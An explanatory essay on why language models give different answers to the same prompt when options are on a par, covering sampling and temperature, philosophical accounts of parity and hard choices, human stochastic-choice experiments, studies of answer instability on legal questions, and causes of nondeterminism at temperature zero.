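# Should a language model give the same answer every time when the options are on a par?

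## What does "on a par" mean, and what is resampling?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Most of these models select words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different replies. Often only the phrasing differs, but sometimes the answer does too, which is hardest to interpret when the question may have no single best answer.

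A user asks a model to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Lisbon is cheaper, while Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture. The model replies "Lisbon". The user opens a new conversation, sends the same message, and gets "Barcelona". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses this pair of cities as an example of a low-stakes choice that can still be hard.

This episode can be read in three ways, which can all be true at once. The first is that the model has a flaw. Nothing about the cities or the user changed between the two replies, so neither reply rests on a settled judgement, and a user who sees only one gets a false idea of how firm it is. The second is that the variation is an accurate signal, because if neither city is better, a model that answered "Lisbon" every time would wrongly suggest that Lisbon is. The third is that the variation is a weakness. Anyone who dislikes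 the first answer can keep asking until the other comes up, and an agent willing to swap either city for the other might accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer. How far each reading holds depends on how the model produced the two replies and how the cities compare.

### How a model draws an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns those scores into probabilities, selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The softmax formula does the conversion:

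$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much the differences between scores affect the probabilities. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "Lisbon" with a score of 2.0 and "Barcelona" with a score of 1.5. The formula then gives these probabilities:

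| Temperature | Lisbon | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.438 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but neither changes the ranking of the options. To sample at temperature 1, the computer generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It writes "Lisbon" if the number is below 0.622 and "Barcelona" otherwise.

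Nobody can divide by zero, so software that offers a temperature of zero simply takes the token with the highest score. Hydari and Iqbal point out an oddity here. If two tokens have exactly the same top score, the formula keeps them at even odds however low the temperature goes, whereas the software typically takes whichever token comes first in the vocabulary list. The answer is then perfectly regular, and the reason for it is a position in a list. (Answers from real services can vary even at temperature zero, because of how the servers carry out the arithmetic.)

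Developers often can't adjust the temperature of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says requests must omit the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit it. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model card allows only 1.0 or no value. A company that wants steadier answers from these models has to use a method other than lowering the temperature.

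### From tokens to verdicts

A real reply is longer than one word, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, 2026). Many different replies recommend Lisbon. Some praise the food, some praise the prices, and a few start with Barcelona and then switch to Lisbon. The probability of the answer "Lisbon" is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that recommend Lisbon. The **answer distribution** is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to one fixed prompt.

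This definition distinguishes a change in verdict from a change in wording. "Go to Lisbon" and "I'd pick Lisbon, mainly for the cost" give the same verdict in different words. Hydari and Iqbal make a similar distinction for AI agents, which act as well as write. Differences in how a customer-support agent phrases an apology matter little, but the agent may also take different actions on the same complaint, asking a clarifying question in one run and recommending that a human take the case in another.

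The definition also matters for models that reason before answering. By the time such a model writes the name of a city, its reasoning may have made that name almost certain, and the chance event that decided the answer may lie hundreds of tokens earlier. Looking only at the probabilities for the last word would miss it. The practical way to estimate the answer distribution is to **resample**, which means giving the same model the identical prompt many times and counting the verdicts. The share of resamples that give the most common answer is the **agreement rate**. If the model's answer distribution is 62% Lisbon and 38% Barcelona, the agreement rate over many resamples will be about 62%, and two fresh replies will contradict each other 47% of the time, so the holiday-maker's experience would not be unusual.

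### Four reasons why a question looks open

An **underdetermined question** is one that the available facts and reasons do not settle. This has at least four possible explanations, and what a model should do depends on which one applies.

Perhaps one option is better and the model does not know which. If the user wants whichever city will have less rain in the second week of May, one of them will very probably be drier, and a better forecast would help.

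The options may be in an **exact tie**, which means they are equally good and any improvement to one makes it the better option. For example, suppose two identical hotel rooms on the same corridor have the same price. There is nothing more to find out, and a one-euro discount on either room would make it the better choice.

Perhaps the options are **on a par**, or else incomparable. The user knows all there is to know about both cities and has thought about price and architecture, and still neither trip is better, yet it would be wrong to call them equal. Options on a par are comparable all the same; incomparable options are not. (Wang uses "incommensurable" to cover both.)

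The question itself may also be vague or incomplete. "Which is nicer?" has no precise meaning, and a user who hasn't mentioned a budget may have left out the deciding fact. The model can learn the budget by asking the user, but not by thinking more about Lisbon. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the reply could change the outcome.

Each of these can occur with a nearly even answer distribution. Wang points out that uncertainty and equality can raise entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, just as incommensurability can. We therefore can't tell from a count of 62 to 38 which explanation is right, and have to look at the options themselves.

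### Completeness and the small-improvement argument

The idea that two options might be neither ranked nor equal conflicts with the completeness axiom, a standard assumption in decision theory (the formal study of choice). Under this axiom, for any two options A and B, an agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them, meaning that it regards them as equal. If "A ≽ B" means "the agent likes A at least as much as B", the axiom requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair. An agent has **incomplete preferences** if, for some pair, it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Any single numerical scale that places every option, such as the utility function of economics or the reward that engineers train a system to maximise, presupposes completeness.

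The best-known case against completeness is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2017) presents it for values in *Hard Choices*, and it also applies to the holiday. Let Lisbon+ be the same trip to Lisbon with a free breakfast.

1. Lisbon is neither better nor worse than Barcelona, as a holiday for this user.
2. Lisbon+ is better than Lisbon.
3. Lisbon+ is not better than Barcelona.
4. If Lisbon and Barcelona were equally good, anything better than Lisbon would also be better than Barcelona. Lisbon+ would then be better than Barcelona, which contradicts step 3. So the two cities are not equally good.
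5. Therefore Lisbon is not better than Barcelona, not worse, and not equal to it.

Chang named the argument, but the idea is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh, traces a version about preferences to Leonard Savage (1954) and to Duncan Luce (1958), who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz's well-known 1986 version is about choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

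The argument depends mostly on step 3. Anyone who rejects it has to believe that a breakfast can decide which of two cities is better. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* has a similar case, in which a Swede is torn between polar bears in Manitoba and a beach in Florida, and the price of one trip changes by five kronor. Elson allows that such a small sum could be decisive, but only in very special circumstances. The improvement has to be real. If it is too slight to notice, Chang advises making it bigger until the improved option is definitely better than the original.

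When a person has no preference between two options, a small improvement to one may not create a preference, but a large one can. Wang takes from Hájek and Rabinowicz the idea that a choice is hard when more than one way of weighing the considerations is permissible. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. If the only permissible weighting is half and half, the cities tie at 6.5, and raising Lisbon's cost score to 8.5 puts it ahead, 6.75 to 6.5. But suppose any weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. Barcelona then wins by 0.6 points at a weight of 0.4, and Lisbon wins by 0.6 at a weight of 0.6. After the same half-point improvement to Lisbon, Barcelona still wins by 0.4 at a weight of 0.4 and Lisbon wins by 0.9 at a weight of 0.6, so there is still no overall winner. Only a large improvement, such as raising Lisbon's cost score to 10,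 puts it ahead on every permissible weighting.

The argument also provides a practical check, the **small-improvement test**, which involves improving one option slightly and seeing whether there is still no preference. If there is still none, the options were not exactly tied.

### Parity and its rivals

The argument so far is that none of the three usual relations holds between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang argues that options like these can still be compared, because they can stand in a fourth relation, parity.

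Part of the case for parity is that the missing ranking is not just missing knowledge. Suppose someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still does not taste better than the sorbet. The taster is the authority on which dessert tastes better to them now, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. The example applies less well to a chatbot, which has no such authority over what a user would enjoy.

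To show that the options are still comparable, Chang uses a chain of cases. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor because he is better. Chang finds it implausible that one small step along a single dimension could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. The weak point is the claim about small steps, which resembles the reasoning in the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

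In her positive account, Chang describes the difference in value between two things by its direction and its size. One weight or length can only be more than, less than or equal to another, but values also have qualities, and Chang sees no reason to expect them to behave like weights.

| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one? | Is its size above zero? | Effect of a small improvement to A |
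|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes | A remains better |
| Exact tie | No | No | A becomes better |
| On a par | No | Yes | A need not become better |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | Does not apply | A need not become better |

Philosophers disagree about this account. Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that often no comparison holds at all. John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. One of the usual three relations may apply, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome's argument relies on a "collapsing principle", by which, if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Erik Carlson's counterexample is a pair of philosophers who match in everything except that Alf has more rhetorical skill than Beth. Beth is definitely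 not the better philosopher, yet it may be unclear whether Alf is. Elson thinks such cases refute the principle but defends the vagueness view without it. Elson argues that everyone already accepts vague "exchange rates" between, say, price and excitement, so a new relation needs a special justification. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The Small Improvement Argument* that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

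Others deny that any options are left unranked. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that every comparative expression in ordinary language ranks the things it applies to, so either Lisbon is at least as good as Barcelona or Barcelona is at least as good as Lisbon. On the ignorance view, people who face a hard choice don't know which. The small-improvement test does not rule this out, because a traveller who doesn't know which city is better, and thinks the gap may be wide, still won't know when one trip includes a free breakfast.

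These disputes affect the list of four reasons. If Broome is right, cases of apparent parity belong with the vague questions. If the ignorance view is right, they belong with the questions whose answer the model does not know. The test rules out only an exact tie. But on all these accounts, the person choosing hasn't judged either city better, and a model in that position still has to reply.

### What a model could do

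One policy is to give the same pick every time, so every user who sends the prompt gets Lisbon. The pick is still arbitrary, because a developer's choice or an accident of training determined it once for everyone.

A second policy is to pick at random each time. **Picking** means selecting an option without a reason to favour it. Wang considers this entirely appropriate for Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for graver choices, such as whether Sartre's student should join the Free French or care for his mother. Ordinary sampling, unlike a fair coin toss, can favour one option. A model with a 62–38 answer distribution favours Lisbon, perhaps for no good reason.

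The model could also make one arbitrary pick, record it and keep to it. Two users may then get different cities, but each keeps getting the same one. This requires some memory between conversations. Without it, the model picks again in each new conversation.

Finally, the model could report that nothing settles the matter. It can combine this with any of the other policies by saying that neither city is better given what the user has told it, then naming one if the user wants a pick. But the report has to fit the case. In the example about rain in May, the model should say that it doesn't know, and when the user never mentioned a budget, it should ask about money.

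## What does reason require when the reasons do not settle a choice?

A model that names Lisbon over another city when neither is better chooses without a reason to prefer Lisbon. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether a rational agent can do this. The best-known case is Buridan's ass, a donkey midway between two identical piles of hay. It starves because it always goes to the nearer pile, and neither is nearer.

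The problem of choosing between equal options is older than the story of Buridan's donkey. Around 350 BC, Aristotle described a man, as hungry as he is thirsty, who stands between food and drink and has to stay where he is. Aristotle was mocking Anaximander's theory that the Earth keeps still because equal forces act on it from every side. The Persian philosopher al-Ghazali (1058–1111) turned the case into a question about the will, using the example of a man who wants two similar dates and can take only one. Al-Ghazali thought the man would surely take one, because he has a capacity for telling similar things apart. Later in the twelfth century, Averroes replied that the man prefers eating a date to eating none, but has no preference between the two dates. Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, held that someone who judges two courses equal can only suspend judgement until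 circumstances change. He never wrote about the donkey, which later writers invented to make fun of him.

Averroes' reply contains the usual solution. The donkey can also stay put, but that is worse than going to either pile. So it has a strong reason to go to one of them, though no reason to go to the left one in particular. The same holds for options on a par. If a user wants a holiday and neither city is better, going nowhere is worse than going to either. Buridan's advice still makes sense when waiting does little harm and may bring new information, as when a model asks about the budget before it answers. But once the user has said everything relevant and wants a city, refusing to name one only leaves them without a suggestion.

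### Picking and choosing

In their 1977 article "Picking and Choosing", Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose when they select an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have either than neither. A shopper who wants tomato soup chooses it over other soups, but picks which can of it to take. Tossing a coin still involves picking, because someone has to decide which can is heads.

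Their definition assumes indifference, which fits an exact tie. People can also select without a reason when options are on a par, but Chang thinks they shouldn't do so by coin toss. In *Hard Choices*, she calls it irrational to flip a coin between a career in law and one in philosophy. Yet she accepts "drifting", which means ending up in law because it is the easiest path or would please one's parents, without standing behind either consideration. It is not obvious why drifting is rational if tossing a coin is not. Perhaps the coin-tosser treats the careers as interchangeable, even though each offers something the other lacks. That difference is a good reason to think carefully before selecting, but it doesn't make either career a mistake.

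### Near-ties and Lamport's principle

Exact ties are rare, but in a 1984 paper the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that the donkey can also starve if it starts at some points near the centre. His "Buridan's Principle" is that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values.

Lamport's argument places the piles at positions 0 and 1 and starts the donkey at *x*, anywhere from 0 to 1. Let *f*(*x*) be the donkey's position at a fixed deadline. A donkey that starts at a pile stays there, so *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that *f* is continuous, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the donkey ends up. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between, so for some starting point *f*(*x*) = ½, and the donkey is halfway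 between the piles at the deadline. With a later deadline, a different starting point leaves the donkey halfway. A rule such as "go left if in doubt" doesn't help, because the donkey must then decide whether it is in doubt, and that also depends on a continuous input.

Electrical engineers face this problem when a circuit that must convert a voltage into a 0 or a 1 hovers between the two, a condition called metastability. The probability that it is still hovering falls exponentially with time, so waiting a little longer makes failure extremely unlikely.

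A language model does not get stuck in this way, because it stores its scores to a limited number of digits and the software selects a token in a limited number of steps even if two scores are equal. But a procedure that always picks one of two options has to switch from one to the other somewhere. Suppose the score for "Lisbon" is 0.01 higher than the score for "Barcelona", and a trivial rewording of the prompt makes it 0.01 lower. Software that takes the highest score switches from always choosing Lisbon to always choosing Barcelona. With sampling at temperature 1, the probability of Lisbon only falls from 50.25% to 49.75%, although each reply still names one city or the other.

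Lamport's result is about how long decisions take. It does not establish whether selecting without a reason is rational, or imply that a coin toss should settle near-ties. If one hotel room is a euro cheaper than an otherwise identical one, it is the better choice, and the remaining question is whether finding the difference is worth the effort.

### Does yesterday's pick bind today's?

The donkey in the story chooses only once. If it found the same two piles every morning and went left yesterday, would it have to go left today?

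There is a simple argument that reason does not require the same choice every time. Suppose a donkey has two equally good piles of hay, and it eats from the left one yesterday and the right one today. Both piles were permissible yesterday, and nothing relevant has changed, so both are permissible today. Neither choice breaks a requirement on its own. The combination could be an error only if some further requirement linked the two days. One candidate is the principle of treating like cases alike, but the donkey already follows it by regarding the piles as equally good each morning. The principle rules out ranking the piles differently when there is no difference between them, and the donkey can switch piles without changing how it ranks them.

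This argument applies to what an agent does, but not to everything it says. Someone who tells a friend "Lisbon is better for you" on Monday and "Barcelona is better for you" on Tuesday has said something false at least once, if neither the friend nor the cities have changed. If the cities are on a par, both statements are false. "If you want me to pick, go to Lisbon" doesn't claim that Lisbon is better, so the speaker can suggest Barcelona in the same way the next day without error. Whether a model is mistaken when it varies its answers can therefore depend on how it phrases them.

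The argument also leaves out that the two picks are often connected. A traveller who has booked a flight to Lisbon should book a hotel there too, because a flight to one city and a hotel in the other are of little use together. Even a reversible booking makes a difference, since cancelling costs money. The fee needed to settle the choice depends on how the options compared before the booking. A one-euro cancellation fee is enough to break an exact tie, but it may not be enough when the options are on a par. On the earlier scores for cost and architecture, a fee that lowers Barcelona's cost score from 5 to 4.5 still leaves Barcelona 0.4 points ahead when cost has its lowest permissible weight, 0.4. The fee settles the choice only if it lowers that cost score below 3.5.

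Other people's plans can also matter. If a friend has bought a ticket to Lisbon to join the traveller, switching to Barcelona lets the friend down. A promise makes the reason not to switch stronger and more explicit. On Chang's account, a promise requires someone else to accept it, and it triggers a reason that depends on facts such as that person's reasonable expectation.

### Commitment as a way to create a reason

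In *Hard Choices*, Chang proposes that a person can resolve a hard choice alone. She separates "given" reasons, which come from facts about the options or from what a person wants, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can commit to one feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That feature then provides a second reason in addition to the given one, and the person may have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else facing the same careers can commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, without either of them having misjudged the options.

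It is doubtful whether willing something can make it a reason. Chang compares it to stipulating what a word means, an act that presupposes that it can succeed. A sceptic can reply that many acts presuppose this and still fail, and that other speakers can at least go along with a stipulated meaning. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, add that commitment may only postpone the problem. Someone who has committed to favouring P over R may then have to choose between P and an improved version of R, and find that reasons do not settle that choice either.

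Even if Chang is right, her view doesn't require anyone to repeat yesterday's pick. A commitment lasts only as long as the person stands behind it, and they can undo it at any moment. This is how Chang distinguishes it from **resolute choice**, which means making a plan and keeping to it even when a later choice, taken alone, would permit something else. A traveller who committed to Lisbon yesterday and still stands behind it has a reason to go there today. If the commitment has lapsed, the cities are on a par again, apart from any costs or promises it led to. A traveller who merely drifted towards Lisbon never had this reason to go.

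### A chooser with no memory

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots, a term they also apply to recruitment chatbots, cannot settle hard choices by commitment, which means creating a reason by an act of will. Doing this takes a normative power, the kind of authority people use when they make promises and sign contracts. A robot may select one option over another, but in their view its selection creates no new reason, because it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect.

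Laitinen and Sahlgren object to designers committing on a robot's behalf by programming it always to prefer P to R. They argue that such a robot no longer recognises the choice as hard, and that the fixed preference produces new hard choices elsewhere. They also doubt that designers have the right kind of authority. Nobody can make a meeting's decision for it in advance, and someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the result without exercising the voters' right to decide. Users do have authority over their own affairs, but a robot that acts independently makes the selection without them. It could stop and phone the user, but it would then be less autonomous.

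That last worry applies more to systems that act for a user than to systems that only give advice. A chatbot that suggests Lisbon leaves the decision to the user, who can commit to Lisbon or ignore the suggestion, while an agent that books the trip makes the decision itself. Whether the model can commit may therefore not matter much for a user who only wants advice.

If a model has no memory between conversations, then even if it could commit to Lisbon on Monday, the commitment would not carry over to a new conversation on Tuesday. Nor would it carry over when the same prompt is resampled, because the prompt contains nothing about the earlier answer. But if the model can see that it has already booked a flight to Lisbon, either earlier in the same conversation or in a calendar, it should look for a hotel in Lisbon.

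Reliance doesn't depend on what the model remembers. A user who bought a ticket because of Monday's reply has something to lose if they follow Tuesday's. The reason to stick with Lisbon is real, but the model cannot take account of it unless the user mentions the ticket. The company that offers the model does keep records, however, and it can promise customers steady answers. Having made such a promise, it has a reason to provide them, whatever the model can or cannot will. (Whether different customers are owed the same answer is a separate issue of fairness.)

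Laitinen and Sahlgren end with a simpler idea that they think deserves a closer look, which is that the robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. It would first have to recognise that the choice is hard, which may be difficult if Chang is right about parity. Rankings usually give each item a score, but parity is not transitive. Lisbon can be on a par with Barcelona, and Barcelona with Lisbon plus breakfast, although Lisbon plus breakfast is better than Lisbon. Training data would have to record which pairs are on a par, and there are far more pairs than items.

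### What people do when the same choice comes back

People also vary their answers, and economists have tested whether they do it on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose repeatedly between the lotteries in each of ten pairs. Some pairs had a clearly better lottery, but the four "hard" pairs did not. In one hard pair, the first lottery offered a three-in-four chance of 38 tokens and a one-in-four chance of 77, and the second offered an even chance of 16 or 94. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar, and the students were paid for one randomly selected round.

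In the first part of the experiment, the repeats were far apart and the students did not know about them. Ninety per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part, the same question came up three times in a row and the students were told so, and 71% varied at least once. Almost all the variation was on hard pairs. On any single hard pair, between 33% and 48% of the students varied when the repeats came in a row. The students could also sometimes pay one token to have a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once.

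Agranov and Ortoleva then asked the students why they had varied their answers. Two assistants classified the written replies and agreed on 52 students who had varied when the same question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had done it deliberately, six had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent. The rest gave no answer or denied varying. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". About 70% of the deliberate group mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. Response times fit this account. When a hard pair was repeated in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

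Hedging is a puzzling reason to choose each lottery some of the time. Only one round counted, so a student who did this left to chance which lottery they would get and did not combine the winnings. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the value of such a mixture is an average of the two lotteries' values, so it can't exceed the value of the better one.

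Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which a person considers several utility functions and judges each option by the lowest utility that any of them assigns it. The holiday scores illustrate a simplified version. Lisbon and Barcelona each score 6.2 on their least favourable weighting, while a fair coin toss between them averages 6.5 on every weighting. A cautious traveller would therefore prefer the toss to either city, and so would have a reason to randomise. In a later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) accept a second interpretation of such behaviour, that people have incomplete preferences and randomise because they cannot compare the options.

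The pattern also appears with larger stakes and in choices other than gambles. With stakes ten times higher, half of 26 students at Caltech varied their answers to one hard question asked three times in a row. In another test, 42% of 57 students switched between an equal split of money among three people and a larger but very unequal total. The 2022 survey by Agranov and Ortoleva also describes German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that only one would count. Fourteen per cent submitted inconsistent rankings with no strategic reason to do so. When Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had subjects make the same choice twenty times, those who mixed their answers in one kind of task tended to mix them in others.

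Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that the variation instead comes from noise in how the brain computes values, at least when repeats are far apart. This noise changes the answer more often when the options are close in value. They note that in the original experiment the expected values of the hard pairs differed by at most 7.25 tokens and those of the easy pairs by at least 15, so "hard" may simply have meant "close". In a new experiment with 103 students in Zurich, they measured how often each student selected each lottery over four spread-out repeats, then let the students set the odds directly. If the students had varied their choices deliberately, these odds should have matched their earlier frequencies. Students who ever asked for a mixture chose an average of 1.7 mixtures that matched their earlier behaviour and 9.5 that did not.

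In their third experiment, 221 people online took a coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost money. The original 29% was the share of people who paid at least once, and the comparable figure here is about 25% (56 of 221). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the results for repeats in a row are convincing evidence that some people like to randomise when the opportunity is obvious. They add that announcing the repeats may have led students to think the experimenters expected them to vary their answers.

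A replication by Adamo and Coricelli supports this. *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* repeated the original design with 49 students in Los Angeles and recorded their mouse movements. Of these students, 84% varied their answers when the repeats were far apart and 65% did when the repeats came in a row. A mouse path that bends towards the rejected option is a common sign of indecision. When the repeats came in a row, the paths straightened sharply after the first answer, as they would if the student had made a plan and was carrying it out. When the repeats were far apart, the paths stayed just as bent each time. Adamo and Coricelli think that students were balancing their answers across the experiment, but the paths would also stay bent if students were weighing the lotteries afresh each time. On the hard pairs, variation in one part of the experiment did not predict variation in the other, which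 makes a single cause less likely.

A model that someone resamples differs from both groups of students. It cannot plan a mixture of answers over several repeats, because it doesn't know that there will be any. It also cannot try to be consistent, the way people often do. In the online experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, about 198 of the 221 participants noticed that some questions were repeated, and 167 of those said they had tried to give the same answer.

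## How often do models change their answer when only the sample changes?

In published studies, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer ranges from less than 1% to more than 90%. The studies differ in their models and questions, and also in how the researchers counted changes and how many times they asked each question.

### Three ways to count

Suppose a model answers four questions ten times each, and each question has two possible answers.

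| Question | Lisbon–Barcelona | Agreement rate | Normalized entropy | Any disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is further south? | 10–0 | 100% | 0 | No |
| Which has more buildings by Gaudí? | 0–10 | 100% | 0 | No |
| Which is better on a small budget? | 9–1 | 90% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Where should I go on holiday? | 6–4 | 60% | 0.97 | Yes |
| **All four** | | 87.5% on average | 0.36 on average | 50% of questions |

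The agreement rate counts only the most common answer. **Normalized entropy** also takes account of how the model spreads the remaining answers, which matters when there are more than two options:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

*K* is the number of possible answers and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of samples that gave answer *k*. The result is 0 if every sample gives the same answer and 1 if all *K* answers come up equally often. The result depends heavily on *K*. A 6–4 split scores 0.97 when two answers are possible but only 0.42 when five are, because three of the five answers never came up.

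The simplest measure is the share of questions with **any disagreement** between runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, instead report the share of questions on which every run agrees, counted separately for the full text and for the answer. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions ten times each at temperature zero, it gave the same answer every time on half of them, but it did not write the same text all ten times for any of them.

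The more times a model is sampled, the more likely at least one disagreement becomes. Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% of the time and the alternative 10% of the time. Three samples will all agree about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and twenty will all agree only about 12% of the time. Researchers will therefore usually call this model consistent if they ask three times and inconsistent if they ask twenty times. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one disagreement when there are two possible answers.

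| Probability of the main answer | 3 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 60% | 72% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Twenty identical answers don't prove that a model always gives the same answer. If a model gives its most common answer with 86% probability, it will still give that answer twenty times in a row about 5% of the time.

Small samples also make the agreement rate look too high. A fair coin has a true agreement rate of 50%, but at least two of any three tosses match, so the rate measured from three tosses averages 75%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of replies 50 times per question. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

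### Five hundred split appeals

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 decisions from the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one of three judges dissented. They left out very short cases, which tend to be decided on procedure, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme instructed it to make the two sides equally strong, give no hint of the result, and change the names, since the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

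For each question, the researchers asked the model which party should prevail and told it to think step by step. In a follow-up message, they asked it to name one party. They put each question to three models 20 times at temperature zero, and they also fixed GPT-4o's random seed. They called a model unstable on a question if it named each party at least once.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. o1, which runs only at temperature 1, was tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14 of them (28%, ±12 percentage points). These models date from 2024, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a later study of legal interpretation, varies the prompt instead of repeating it.

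The models mostly changed their answers on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. If instability were independent across models, the expected number would be about 11.5, so there was some overlap, but not much. The correlations between any two models' agreement rates were also low, from 0.12 to 0.18. Instability seems to depend more on where each model's own weighing of the arguments comes out nearly even than on how open a question is. If it only reflected openness, the models should have been unstable on many of the same questions.

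A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. In one case, the legal test was whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The models found that the limit met this test in some runs and failed it in others. This fits Wang's account of hard choices, on which more than one weighting of the considerations is permissible, but it also fits the possibility that one weighting is correct and neither the model nor the expert could tell which.

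### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero should produce the same text. It often doesn't, because the scores themselves change slightly from run to run.

The changes come from rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits could get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and a model's scores depend on an enormous number of sums.

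The answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why, as summarised by Hydari and Iqbal. A server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a batch of a given size. But the batch size changes with how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up the sums. This is a better explanation than the common earlier one, that processors working on a sum in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. It also fits a small test by Atil and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 8B's output stopped varying when they ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up a server.

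These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. A rounding error might swap "Lisbon" and "Barcelona" if they score 2.0001 and 2.0000, but no plausible rounding error will swap them if they score 2.0 and 1.5.

A long reply has many more places where this can happen. If one token in a thousand were that close, a 700-token reply would contain at least one such token about half the time. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the reply can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of thought and affect how often the final answer is right.

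Different reasoning often leads to the same verdict, though. A rounding error can change the model's choice between the two cities only if some of the reasoning it might write leads to "Barcelona" and some to "Lisbon". That may be why temperature zero did so little to make answers to the legal questions consistent, since the models wrote long analyses of cases with good arguments on both sides. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only guess at the cause, because the companies don't disclose how their servers work.

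### What the repair fixes

Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix that uses **batch-invariant** kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, the model Qwen3-8B produced identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the kernels reduced the text the server could produce per second by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

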